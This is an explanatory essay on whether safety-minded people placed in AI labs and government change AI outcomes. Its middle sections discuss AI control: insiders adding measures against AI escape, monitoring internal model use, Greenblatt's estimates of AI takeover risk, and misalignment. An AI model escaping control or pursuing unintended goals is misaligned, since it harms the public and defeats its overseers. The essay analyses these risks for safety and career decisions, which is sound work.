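# Effective altruists in senior government and AI lab roles: how much individual placement can shift outcomes

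## What placement means, who was placed and how a difference would be measured

Since about 2015, people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have taken jobs close to the decisions about it. Some founded or joined frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others went into government institutes, ministries and the offices of legislators. Many came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. They hoped to make it less likely that humans would lose control of AI, or that someone would use it to cause mass casualties or seize power. Observers disagree about whether their presence changed anything, partly because they disagree about what would count as a change.

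### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

Effective altruism grew from an argument the philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. He argued that if people ought to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child, they ought also to give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. According to a short AFP history carried by The Standard, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which compares charities by their results. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The movement later took up AI through longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority, and through the rationalists, a neighbouring online community. The rationalists' central figure, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, had warned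 since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

As GiveWell (2017) explains, its partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, became a separate grant-maker called Open Philanthropy. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) ranks causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much additional money could achieve. AI risk attracted little money in 2015, when the organisation began funding safety research. By October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). The movement also funds other causes. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and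 development has received much more money than AI for many years (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

### Who holds the posts

Placement means a safety-minded person holding a post with a say in AI decisions. A safety-minded person takes catastrophic risk from AI seriously enough to act on it at work, whether or not that person cares for EA. The posts differ greatly in power, and their holders differ in how they stand towards the movement:

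- Lab founder: Dario and Daniela Amodei, who founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021, do not call themselves effective altruists.
- Lab director: Holden Karnofsky, an open and leading proponent of EA, joined OpenAI's board in 2017 and now works at Anthropic.
- Safety lead: Paul Christiano, who ran a team at OpenAI working on how to make language models do what people intend, has close connections to the movement.
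- Senior official: Jason Matheny, who held White House technology posts under President Biden and then ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, has similar connections.
- Legislative fellow: Max Katz went to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022 on a fellowship that Open Philanthropy paid for, a connection through funding that leaves Katz's own views open.

The Amodeis are the hardest to classify. AFP reports that Dario Amodei says he is not part of the movement, but that people consider him a key figure in its early days. Karnofsky was once Dario's roommate and is now married to Daniela. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Time magazine found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, and that neither sibling has identified as an effective altruist.

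Other people gave Christiano and Matheny the label. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile opinion piece, calls Christiano a key figure in EA circles. It also argues that many adherents avoid the name because of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and EA donor whom a court later sentenced for fraud, and that a reader can recognise them anyway. That may be true of some people, but the method is risky because anyone who worries aloud about AI can be given the label. The same article assigns EA views to the co-author of a government-funded report who had denied being an effective altruist. A person's decisions depend on whether they take the risk from AI seriously, and the label is a weak guide to that.

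### Two ways in

Some insiders arrived through programmes that donors created to place people in policy roles. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for a Washington fellowship for people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society. It expected most fellows to have no policy experience. The programme trained them, introduced them to possible hosts in the executive branch, Congress and think tanks, and paid for a placement of six or twelve months, which could be extended to as much as two years. Fellows who found no host left the programme.

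The grant record of Open Philanthropy (2022) lists the first cohort's cost, $2,869,940, and its fifteen members. Ten went to think tanks and other non-profits, where fellows can advise the government but can't make its decisions. The other five went into government, including two to Congress.

Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the project, then turned it into an independent non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that fellows train part-time for about ten weeks and then spend a year or two with a host, most on a base salary of $105,000. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, shows $30.1 million in grants from eleven funders between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures. According to a Horizon job advert, Mediabistro's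 *Program Director, Talent*, the fellowship has helped more than 100 experts into posts.

Horizon denies that it serves anyone's agenda. It told the Washington Examiner, for *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work. The article reports nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and cites a person close to the institute who said that some fellows are sceptical of EA. Some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments. However, the EA movement's own website advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under the heading of global catastrophic risks, which probably tilts the applicant pool even if Horizon does no ideological screening. The number of safety-minded people the programme placed is therefore at most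 the total number of fellows, and possibly far fewer.

Donors also pay for earlier steps, after which people still have to get a job. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* gives as examples MATS (a research training programme in Berkeley), BlueDot's online courses, and career advice like that offered by the non-profit 80,000 Hours.

The other route is ordinary hiring, which is the usual one at the labs. Forlini (2026) writes in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many EA adherents went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed both in AI's promise and in its capacity for great harm, and that safety work attracted them most. American agencies also hired more than 150 people into AI and related roles in the months after President Biden's executive order of October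 2023, according to the progress report *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* notes that Britain exempted its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) from the usual civil service pay limits so that it could compete for talent. Someone who wins a post in open competition has usually beaten a runner-up, so any measurement of the difference they make has to start by comparing them with that runner-up.

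### The counterfactual effect

The counterfactual effect of a placement is the difference between what happened with this person in the post and what would have happened with the likely replacement. Claims about influence often leave out what would have happened otherwise. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist whom AFP met at an EA conference in October 2026, said that without the movement's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". That may be true, but it is a claim about what would have happened without them, and Yudkowsky was warning about AI before EA took an interest in it.

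For a single decision the effect comes down to a product with a subtraction at the end:

effect = p × s × d × V − C

Here p is the chance that the person is in post when the decision comes. s is the share of the decision that the person controls, measured by how much the chance of the safer outcome rises if they push for it. d is the gap between the person's chance of pushing for the safer course and their replacement's. V is the good that the safer outcome would do. C covers the downsides of getting there, including the years spent, the other job the person gave up, and any help given to a lab that was making the danger worse.

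Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety lead has a 30% chance of still being at a lab when its managers decide whether to delay a risky release. Pressing for a delay raises its chance by 20 percentage points. The safety lead would do so 90% of the time and the likely replacement 40% of the time, so d is 0.5. A delay would cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. The product is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 3 in 10,000. Suppose also that the safety lead is a better engineer than the replacement and speeds the lab up a little, which adds 0.5 in 10,000 to the risk. The net gain is 2.5 in 10,000, which is large if the catastrophe would kill millions.

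Now change only the replacement:

| Chance the replacement presses for delay | d | Risk removed, before costs | Risk removed, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | 3 in 10,000 | 2.5 in 10,000 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.6 in 10,000 | 0.1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | −0.5 in 10,000 |

In the bottom row, the safety lead acts exactly as before, arguing for the delay, perhaps winning it, and possibly remembering it as the best thing they ever did at work. Placing them still has a slightly negative effect, because the replacement would have argued for the delay just as often and would have been worse at building the product.

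A person whose judgement differs sharply from their colleagues' has a high d but a lower p, because they are less likely to get the job and more likely to lose it. Multiplying four separate guesses hides this link between the terms. The formula also leaves out slower kinds of influence, such as whom an insider hires or what habits they leave behind, which a full account would add up over many decisions.

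Some evidence bears on s. TechCongress, a separate programme, has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that one of its fellows, Victoria Houed, worked for the Speaker of the House and learned there that rank, committee and length of service count for more than good ideas. That points to a small share for a newcomer on a one-year term. But Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional aides come to him knowing only that the boss wants "to do something on AI". In an office with no view of its own, the one person who understands the subject may have a considerable share.

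Evidence on d is much thinner. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape it. Even if the fellow did help, the placement may not have made a difference, because the post might otherwise have gone to a national security hawk with no interest in EA, and such hawks also favour limits on chip exports. Founders Pledge, a charity adviser, interviewed current and former fellows for its report *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, and all of them said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. That is useful evidence that the programme changes who enters public service, though it comes from people whom the programme had paid.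 It does not show that fellows make different decisions from those that others would have made in the same posts.

### Inherited norms

A common reason for a small d is that the decision was largely settled before either candidate arrived. An inherited norm, meaning a written or unwritten rule that a leader finds in place on taking office and is expected to follow, can settle a decision this way. At a school where two adults go on every class trip, a new head teacher could decide to send one. But parents would complain and staff would refuse, and in practice heads rarely consider it. A careful head and a careless head would both send two, so replacing one with the other changes nothing, even though each has full formal control of the decision. If the second adult ever saves a child, most of the credit belongs to whoever started the practice, possibly decades earlier.

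Norms can also hinder the person in the role. If a company has always shipped its product on the announced date, its next safety lead will have to oppose that norm to delay a release, and will lose goodwill with every delay.

### Why a quiet record proves little

No AI catastrophe on the scale of the worst outcomes has happened, but this does not show that the people who took jobs to prevent one made a difference. It could also be because AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause one, ordinary commercial caution was sufficient, or everyone was lucky.

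A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how weak the inference is. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 2% without placements and 1% if placements work. The probability of eleven years in a row without a catastrophe is then about 90% if placement works and 80% if it does nothing. Someone who began with even odds between the two should end up about 53% confident that placement works. The real shift is probably even smaller, because the models of 2015 could not have caused such a disaster no matter who managed them. Equally, one catastrophe would not prove that the insiders had achieved nothing, since they might have made it less likely and been unlucky.

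Better evidence has to come from particular decisions where someone recorded what the other participants wanted and researchers can reasonably guess who would otherwise have held the post. Even then, a claim that someone prevented a disaster is about events that did not occur.

There are three competing positions on what placement does. The first is that it works, because a few safety-minded people in the right posts have made choices that their replacements would not have made, and some of those choices lowered the risk. The second is that changing who holds a post makes little difference, because institutional incentives, procedures and inherited norms determine most of what any leader does. The third is that placement did harm by giving talent and respectability to the companies building the dangerous technology and by provoking a political reaction against safety.

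## The case that a few well-placed people change outcomes

People who believe that placement works start from how few decisions, and how few deciders, they think will count. Their argument has four premises:

1. A few decisions about advanced AI will largely settle whether it causes a catastrophe.
2. Few people make those decisions.
3. Those people have discretion, so they could choose either way and keep their posts.
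4. Safety-minded people would use that discretion differently from whoever would otherwise hold the post.

If all four premises are true, a handful of career changes could lower the risk to everyone alive. The premises roughly match the terms multiplied in the counterfactual formula, so the argument fails if any one of them is false.

### Stakes, rivals and cheap measures

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. After nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, he was leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He thinks a frontier lab is better placed than outsiders to publish evidence of alarming behaviour in its own models, set good practice for the industry, support regulation and, at the right moment, turn its AI systems over to safety research.

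The timing of that last decision could matter a lot. Holden Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that even a few months with AI of roughly human ability could yield millions of person-years of work. A lab that spent those months on safety might be much better prepared for the more capable systems that followed. Whoever decided what the AI worked on would have more influence in those months than in many ordinary years.

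Karnofsky also thinks that most of the other people who might make such decisions would make them badly. He told Wiblin that some of Anthropic's rivals don't believe in the risks and some may not care. If everyone who shared his worries left the field, he expects AI progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He acknowledged that his job and his marriage give him a personal stake in the question.

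The premise about discretion is harder to defend, since a company in a race has little room to be generous. Karnofsky suggests looking for measures that cost little. At Open Philanthropy, he saw animal welfare campaigners switch from handing out vegan leaflets to asking companies to buy only cage-free eggs. Companies agreed quickly, sometimes after ten protesters turned up, because the change was cheap. He estimated adherence to the pledges at around half, perhaps more. He believes AI labs could adopt many similarly cheap measures.

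The comparison supports only part of the case for placement, because the egg campaigners were outsiders who won by embarrassing companies. It does support the idea that companies often have room to make cheap improvements, and that someone has to work out what those are. Carlsmith is cautious about more expensive changes, and distrusts stories in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

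### Ten people in a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, considers a hard case in which an AI company is in a great hurry. The company sometimes talks about AI risk but does not take misalignment seriously. Ten of its employees are very worried about misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend.

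The ten have little political capital. Their one advantage is that the company, like many start-ups, lets people build what they choose. They can use that freedom as long as managers find it easier to leave them alone than to fire them, so their measures must use few resources and be very easy for everyone else to comply with. Shlegeris sometimes pictures them with 3% of the company's computing power, or compute. The company will reverse anything that makes a colleague's job harder, but the ten can still do complicated work if they keep the complications inside their own team.

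Within those limits, Shlegeris gives them much the same jobs a responsible company would take on. They can gather concrete evidence of danger so that more people are willing to act. They can introduce measures that make an AI less likely to escape or cause other serious trouble. They can also do research towards a model that people could trust with further work.

He concludes that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company, and that every major developer should have at least some such people. But he does not expect them to make the company safe. He usually takes a proper safety standard to mean a chance below 1% that a developer's AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and he doubts that companies under competitive pressure will hold themselves to that.

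Many more worried people would be outside the careless company than inside it, and Shlegeris wants them to do research that the ten people inside can use. If the company leads the field, its more responsible rivals should perhaps prioritize research it could adopt over securing their own systems. If it is one of several equally advanced companies, the ten should concentrate on stopping their own employer from causing a catastrophe and leave research for the public good to people at other companies.

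### The dispute over what ten people could do

Commenters objected strongly to the scenario. Rohin, drawing on experience at Google, argued that "approximately zero useful things" leave everyone else's work untouched. He thought Shlegeris was vastly underestimating how complicated a large company's systems are, and said that even pestering colleagues for information burdens them. Another commenter agreed, saying that staff at such companies get something just about working and move on, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

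One reply was that Google's systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten people would mostly deal with AI the company used internally. Rohin also partly conceded the point, saying he could imagine the ten reviewing internal use after the fact, which would inconvenience few people, especially if they combined it with analysis the company wanted anyway.

The commenters also disagreed about compute. Ten people among a thousand researchers are 1% of the headcount, so a natural first guess is that they would get 1% of the compute. A commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his estimate to 3% argued that much of what the ten wanted would look reasonable from several points of view, so managers would grant them more than their share of the headcount. Rohin adjusted the guess downwards because safety teams don't use especially large amounts of compute, and their projects are presumably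 worth less to the company than other people's, or someone would already be doing them. He arrived at 0.3%, or about 1% for a well-chosen group.

If the company spent a hypothetical $10 billion a year on compute, these estimates would range from $30 million (0.3%) to $300 million (3%). One sceptic questioned whether a careless company would give the larger sum to people working on a subject it didn't care about. The sceptic also thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its alignment team before breaking that promise. But Rohin thought people could do useful safety work with 0.3%, so the disagreement over compute matters less than the tenfold range suggests.

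His doubts about who the ten would be weaken the case more. He pointed out that nothing in the scenario guarantees a good team, and that ten safety researchers picked at random would probably not accomplish much. The reply conceded that at least some of the ten would need a kind of hustle and political savvy that is unusual, though not unknown, among people who work on AI safety. This narrows the claim considerably, because being worried about AI is no longer enough and some of the ten must also be good at getting their way in a company with other priorities. A programme that selects people for technical skill, or for how much they worry about AI, may pick the wrong ones.

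Commenters said the company might also keep its departments from sharing information, although Rohin thought that information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people, even when nobody intends it. They added that the company might decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them, block the ten from publishing evidence of danger, or move its most important work to a small trusted group once AI could replace everyone else. Apart from the remark about OpenAI, both sides argued from intuition and general experience of large companies, so the exchange helps readers understand what the ten would need without establishing how often they would get it.

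### How much ten insiders are worth

Shlegeris developed many of these ideas with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), notes that Greenblatt ranked second among 413 entries for accuracy in forecasting AI in 2025. In October 2025 Greenblatt published *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which sorts possible futures by how hard the world tries to deal with the problem:

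- Plan A: governments reach a strong international agreement, enforce it and slow AI development down.
- Plan B: the American government helps to buy time for safety work.
- Plan C: a leading company spends its own lead over competitors on safety, without much help from government.
- Plan D: perhaps ten people inside each company try to put safety measures in place, much as in Shlegeris's scenario.

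Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, at about 45% under Plan D and about 7% under Plan A. He has since raised his Plan A estimate to about 19%, while his Plan D estimate is still about 45%. The newer figures come from his work on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), which he helped write. In this detailed scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

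These are one forecaster's judgements, but they allow a rough comparison. Plan D already includes the ten insiders, so 45% is the risk with them in post. If the risk without them were 50%, their presence would lower it by five percentage points. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would lower it by 38 points on Greenblatt's first figures and 26 on his later ones. For the ten insiders to matter as much as that move, the risk without them would have to be 83% on the first figures or 71% on the later ones. Someone who thinks the industry is truly reckless could believe that. Anyone who finds those risks too high should conclude that the whole world's effort matters far more than whether each lab employs ten worried people.

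A defender of placement can accept this, because no individual can choose how hard the world tries. If fifty people at five companies together cut the risk of a global catastrophe by five percentage points, each would have cut it by a tenth of a point on average, or one chance in a thousand. Very few careers achieve anything close to that. Insiders might also help move the world to a better plan, since Shlegeris includes gathering evidence of danger among their jobs. But if most of the possible reduction in risk depends on governments, a person choosing a career has a reason to consider government jobs as well as lab jobs.

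### Advice on where to work

The best-known careers advice on the subject, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024), is more hesitant than the argument behind it, concluding that "it's complicated". It recommends considering jobs in safety research, information security, some kinds of governance work, and the design of policies for releasing models safely. It argues that a person in such a job can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it.

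The guide advises people to avoid most other jobs at these companies, including research on more powerful models, marketing, fundraising and operations, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to want it to succeed. It also tells readers to be financially and psychologically ready to quit, and to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company. Some people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that colleagues might change a newcomer's mind for bad reasons.

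80,000 Hours says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there, though it can be a bonus. This advice counts against a strong version of the case for placement. 80,000 Hours bases its case for these jobs mainly on the work itself and what people learn by doing it. It advises those who do want to change minds to use social skills, pick few battles and do their own jobs very well, because colleagues listen to criticism from people who are good at their work. Commenters said much the same about Shlegeris's ten people.

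Carlsmith reached a similar position on whether the employer has to be good. He accepts that someone who joins an organisation usually strengthens whatever it is already doing, so joining a harmful one is harmful by default. But he thinks a person's own work can outweigh this, and he believes it does for some people he knows at companies worse than Anthropic. A critic in the comments replied that Carlsmith had overlooked an obvious alternative, campaigning for a treaty to restrain Anthropic and its competitors. The critic raises a fair question about what Carlsmith gives up by taking the job, since a well-known writer on AI risk might achieve a lot by campaigning instead.

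One argument for agency and legislative posts is that companies can't end the AI race alone. Karnofsky told Wiblin that only rules that bind everyone can do that, and that he sees no way to bring the risk really low without government policy. 80,000 Hours lists two government bodies, the UK AISI and CAISI (the US government's AI testing centre), among its top alternatives to the labs. Legislative posts are most appealing in offices that have no view of their own on AI.

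Some people take government jobs only loosely connected with AI, hoping to be in place when politicians turn to the subject. They learn the legislative process and get to know the people who run it. But that moment may never come, or it may come when they have nothing specific to propose because they spent years gaining influence and very little time working out how to use it. Few government jobs include work on AI catastrophe, and junior officials can't choose their own duties.

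Karnofsky's experience with animal welfare also suggests that one official will usually have less influence over a decision than one lab employee. He said companies changed after a modest push, whereas in government many interested parties fight over every line of every law. A government post therefore probably offers less influence over a more important decision, and whether it is the better choice depends on how much less.

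### Would someone else have done the same?

The replaceability objection, that the runner-up might have done the same, applies to every role discussed so far. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that the next-best candidate would probably have had similar values and skills. The objection is strongest where people worried about AI compete mainly with each other, as they do for many safety jobs.

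80,000 Hours gives little weight to the objection that someone else would do the job anyway. It argues that although hiring is imperfect, a job offer is evidence that the recipient would do the work better than the runner-up. It adds that high salaries and rapid hiring suggest the labs are short of talent, so one more capable person means more work gets done. 80,000 Hours was responding to people who use the objection to excuse harmful jobs, but its points apply equally to helpful ones. However, they concern how well a person works, and a better worker may still make the same decisions as the runner-up.

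Seniority also affects how easily someone can be replaced. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. It found that organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise others, and that this shortage made hiring extremely selective and kept promising candidates out. If a senior researcher declines a job, it may therefore stay unfilled for some time, whereas a junior job probably has other candidates waiting.

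Some people reply that the runner-up takes another useful job, whoever would have had that job takes a third, and the benefit passes down the chain. This is true, but it makes the gain equal to the value of the last job in the chain, the one that would otherwise have stayed empty. That job might be well worth doing and have nothing to do with the famous post at the top.

The most promising answer to the replaceability objection is to take jobs where the runner-up would not share your concerns. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* recommends that people who apply to EA organisations also try for valuable jobs elsewhere, where someone else is less likely to do the same thing in their place. The thread under *Ten people on the inside* applies the same reasoning to AI labs. One comment there exempts Anthropic from the argument, because so many of its staff would already try to implement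 reasonable safety measures that one more adds much less. An additional worried person matters more at a careless company than at a careful one, provided that the careless company hires them and lets them act on their concerns.

Karnofsky's views fit this pattern. He thinks people who build more powerful AI are largely replaceable, since he expects others to take over most of their work if they leave, but that safety-minded people make a real difference. Both can be true if far more people want to build powerful AI than want to make it safe. His case for placement depends on that imbalance lasting. If concern about AI risk became common among able engineers, the runner-up for a job would usually share it, and it would matter less who got the job.

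### What would count as evidence

If this view is right, replacing the person in a post should change decisions even when the pressures on the post stay the same. The change should be largest where colleagues are indifferent to the risk and smallest where most of them already worry about it. Labs with a few committed insiders should adopt cheap safeguards earlier than similar labs without them. Insiders should get their way much less often when it would cost the lab a lot of money, such as by giving up a profitable release.

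If a few well-placed people change outcomes, records of particular decisions should show safety-minded people proposing the safer course while their colleagues opposed it or didn't care. When such people leave, the measures that depended on them should weaken, unless colleagues already treated them as routine. The position would be much weaker if labs under the same commercial pressure behaved alike whoever worked there, or if insiders got their way only when the law, customers or profits already favoured what they wanted.

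## The case that institutions and their inherited norms decide

Many political scientists and sociologists would expect labs under the same commercial pressure to behave alike, whoever works in them. They explain what organisations do mainly by rules, selection and competition, and much less by the views of the people in charge. Their work describes four ways a post can shape its holder more than the reverse: people act as others expect someone in their role to act, long careers filter out unusual candidates, organisations absorb their critics, and competitors overtake anyone who holds back.

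### Doing what the role requires

In *Elaborating the “New Institutionalism”* (2005), James March and Johan Olsen define an institution as a set of rules and practices that stays much the same as individuals come and go. Their essay *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (1998) contrasts two ways of making a decision. Under a logic of consequences, people compare the likely results of their options and choose the best. Under a logic of appropriateness, they match their role to the situation and follow the rule that fits. *The Logic of Appropriateness* (2007), on the blog Organizations and Markets, reduces the logic of appropriateness to three questions: what kind of situation is this, who am I, and what should someone like me do in it?

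Suppose an official at a government testing centre finds that a new AI model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and thinks the public should know. But the test is confidential, and civil servants report such findings to their superiors and let ministers decide what to publish, so the official does the same. A colleague who had never worried about AI would send the same report, so d in the counterfactual formula is close to zero even though the two disagree deeply about the danger.

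People learn these roles gradually. According to March and Olsen, how strongly they identify with an organisation depends on factors such as staff turnover, the ratio of veterans to newcomers, the chances of promotion and job offers from outside. Institutional norms should therefore influence staff more strongly in a ministry where people spend whole careers than in a lab that hires quickly and whose engineers keep getting offers from rivals, unless the lab's newcomers learned much the same norms at their last technology company.

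March and Olsen also think following the rules is usually wise. Rules reflect longer experience than any one person has, so on average they give better and less variable results than a random pick from individuals' unorthodox ideas. This argument is weaker for AI than for most of government. The software industry's habit of releasing early and fixing faults later reflects long experience with faults that engineers could fix after release. No lab has comparable experience with systems that might cause a catastrophe.

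The theory leaves individuals some room. March and Olsen accept that institutions seldom settle behaviour in detail, because rules compete and people interpret them differently. In their 1998 essay, they raise the possibility that people rely more on rules as they gain experience of a situation, which would make a new field like AI unusually open to individual influence. They also suggest that people can influence rule-followers by offering them a different interpretation of the situation. For example, an insider who persuades colleagues that a release is more like a drug trial than a software update changes which rules apply without asking anyone to break one.

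It is often hard to tell whether someone followed a logic of appropriateness or a logic of consequences. Goldmann (2005), in *Appropriateness and consequences*, objects that the two overlap considerably and that it is unclear whether they are theories, perspectives or idealised types. A manager might delay a release because responsible companies do that, because a scandal would be expensive, or for both reasons. To show that a norm decided the matter, a researcher would need a case where the manager followed it despite calculating that another choice would have better consequences.

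### Who reaches the top

Gautam Mukunda's leader filtration theory explains why the runner-up for a top job so often resembles the winner. His measure of a leader's impact, quoted in Big Think's *Measuring Lincoln*, is the same as the counterfactual effect.

In his doctoral thesis, Mukunda (2011) sets out the theory in two stages. First, an organisation evaluates a pool of candidates, often over many years, and drops the unusual ones. The finalists are so alike that it hardly matters who gets the job. Mukunda calls leaders chosen this way filtered. An unfiltered leader bypasses this process and may be very different from the alternatives. In the second stage, the leader faces constraints from inside and outside the organisation. If those are weak, an unfiltered leader can have a very large effect, good or bad.

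Mukunda's British examples are Neville Chamberlain and Winston Churchill. Chamberlain, a filtered prime minister, appeased Germany much as his likely replacements would have. Where his preferences differed from theirs, the government followed theirs. Churchill was unfiltered, and his unusual preferences determined what Britain did.

A test using historians' rankings of American presidents also supported the theory, as unfiltered presidents were overrepresented among both the best and the worst. Mukunda told Boise State Public Radio (2012) that he counted 19 of 40 presidents as unfiltered, compared with at most three British prime ministers since 1832.

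Some of the supporting history is open to dispute. Fortune's sceptical review, *Does experience really count for leaders* (2012), questions Mukunda's view that Thomas Jefferson contributed little to the Louisiana Purchase. Jefferson is Mukunda's example of a filtered president who did what others would have done. Mukunda also classed eight leaders from dictatorships, armies, business and science as unfiltered. But he chose people who already had a reputation for changing history, which leaves out unfiltered leaders who changed nothing.

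The theory implies that in AI, founders have the best chance of making a difference. No large company spent decades evaluating the founders of OpenAI or Anthropic before letting them run a lab. Career officials and executives who rose through a big technology company should matter much less. Even a fellowship involves some filtering, since a congressional office that interviews several fellows will probably take the one who fits in best.

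A filter can also select for the wrong thing. In *Picking Presidents*, Mukunda describes James Buchanan, who was one of the most experienced people ever to become president and whom most historians consider the worst. Southern Democrats could block any nominee who opposed slavery, so only someone who would give way to the South could win the nomination. Similarly, if a lab promotes people who ship products on time, an executive promoted that way is unlikely to start delaying releases, whatever they believed when they joined.

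If presidents are less filtered than prime ministers, American AI policy should change more with the person at the top than British policy does. That would give the president a great deal of influence but give little to safety-minded officials lower down.

### Absorbing the critics

In 1949, the sociologist Philip Selznick published a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity agency that aimed to involve local people in its decisions. *Dusty Books?* (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018) recounts how the agency responded to pressure from powerful outside interests by bringing them into its leadership. They gained a real say over policy, and the agency drifted from its original goals.

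Selznick called this process co-optation and distinguished two forms. Formal co-optation gives outsiders the symbols of authority and some of its burdens, but no actual power. An organisation that does share power tends to do so informally, because openly giving way to pressure would look illegitimate.

Both forms could occur at an AI lab. A lab facing public criticism might appoint a well-known critic to a safety council, where the critic would have a title and have to answer for the lab's decisions but couldn't stop a release. A company that supplies most of the lab's computing power might have no seat on any council, yet managers would consult it before setting a release date. If Selznick was right, a widely advertised safety post is weak evidence that its holder has much influence.

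The outsiders who changed the TVA already had power of their own, which is why the agency wanted to placate them. The ten worried employees in Shlegeris's scenario have very little power, so the TVA case is less encouraging for supporters of placement than it might seem.

Co-optation can also change what the critics themselves want. An EA Forum commenter who had worked on wild animal welfare described looking into placing sympathetic people in American agencies such as the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Environmental Protection Agency. These recruits could nudge a decision in animals' favour when nobody else cared about it. After some interviews and a look at historical cases, the commenter decided against the plan because recruits would probably absorb the agency's values before they had a chance to influence such a decision, and even fairly senior staff often had almost no discretion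 over the outcome. The commenter also thought the recruits could usually do more good elsewhere.

The commenter thought AI labs were probably more flexible than government agencies, but doubted that the principle was very different. The commenter guessed that perhaps one in ten safety researchers who joined a lab would keep their values and get to use them, and called that estimate generous. Someone replied that many effective altruists had taken well-paid jobs so they could donate, and that far more than a tenth of them seemed to have kept their values. The same person conceded that a lab's plans may conflict with those values more directly than a finance company's do. Neither estimate comes from a count of people who joined labs.

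The share of recruits who keep their values makes a big difference, as the invented numbers used earlier for a safety lead show. Suppose each recruit adds 0.5 in 10,000 to the risk by making the lab faster, and only those who keep their values reduce it, by 3 in 10,000 each. If one in ten keeps their values, ten recruits add 5 in 10,000 and remove 3, so the risk rises by 2 in 10,000. The two effects cancel out if about one in six keeps their values.

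### Competition between labs

The argument from competition applies whatever values people hold. Suppose a lab delays a powerful model to make it safer. A rival releases a similar one, and customers switch to it. The rival's revenue attracts investors, and its higher pay attracts some engineers. The rival then builds the next model, and the careful lab has less say over what happens.

Delaying a release might achieve little if a rival is close behind. Suppose the leading lab could release a model today and its nearest rival will have an equally capable one in g months. If the leader waits D months, the world gets that level of capability later by the smaller of D and g. With a rival two months behind, a six-month delay gains only two months. A delay at the second-placed lab gains nothing, no matter who insisted on it. Greenblatt's Plan C, in which a leading company uses its lead for safety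 work, therefore depends on the size of the lead as well as on the company's willingness to use it.

The calculation covers only the date when a capability first appears. A lab can still guard its model against theft or monitor it for misbehaviour during internal use, and neither has to delay the lab much. A careful lab may also make its own model less likely to cause a disaster, even if a rival's model comes out first.

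March and Olsen describe a general version of the competitive argument in their 1998 essay. If competition quickly eliminates everyone who fails to find the best strategy, an observer can predict the outcome from the environment and the competitors' initial interests and resources. March and Olsen doubt that history works this way. They think the pressure to survive is often sporadic and crude, so institutions can last a long time without suiting their surroundings.

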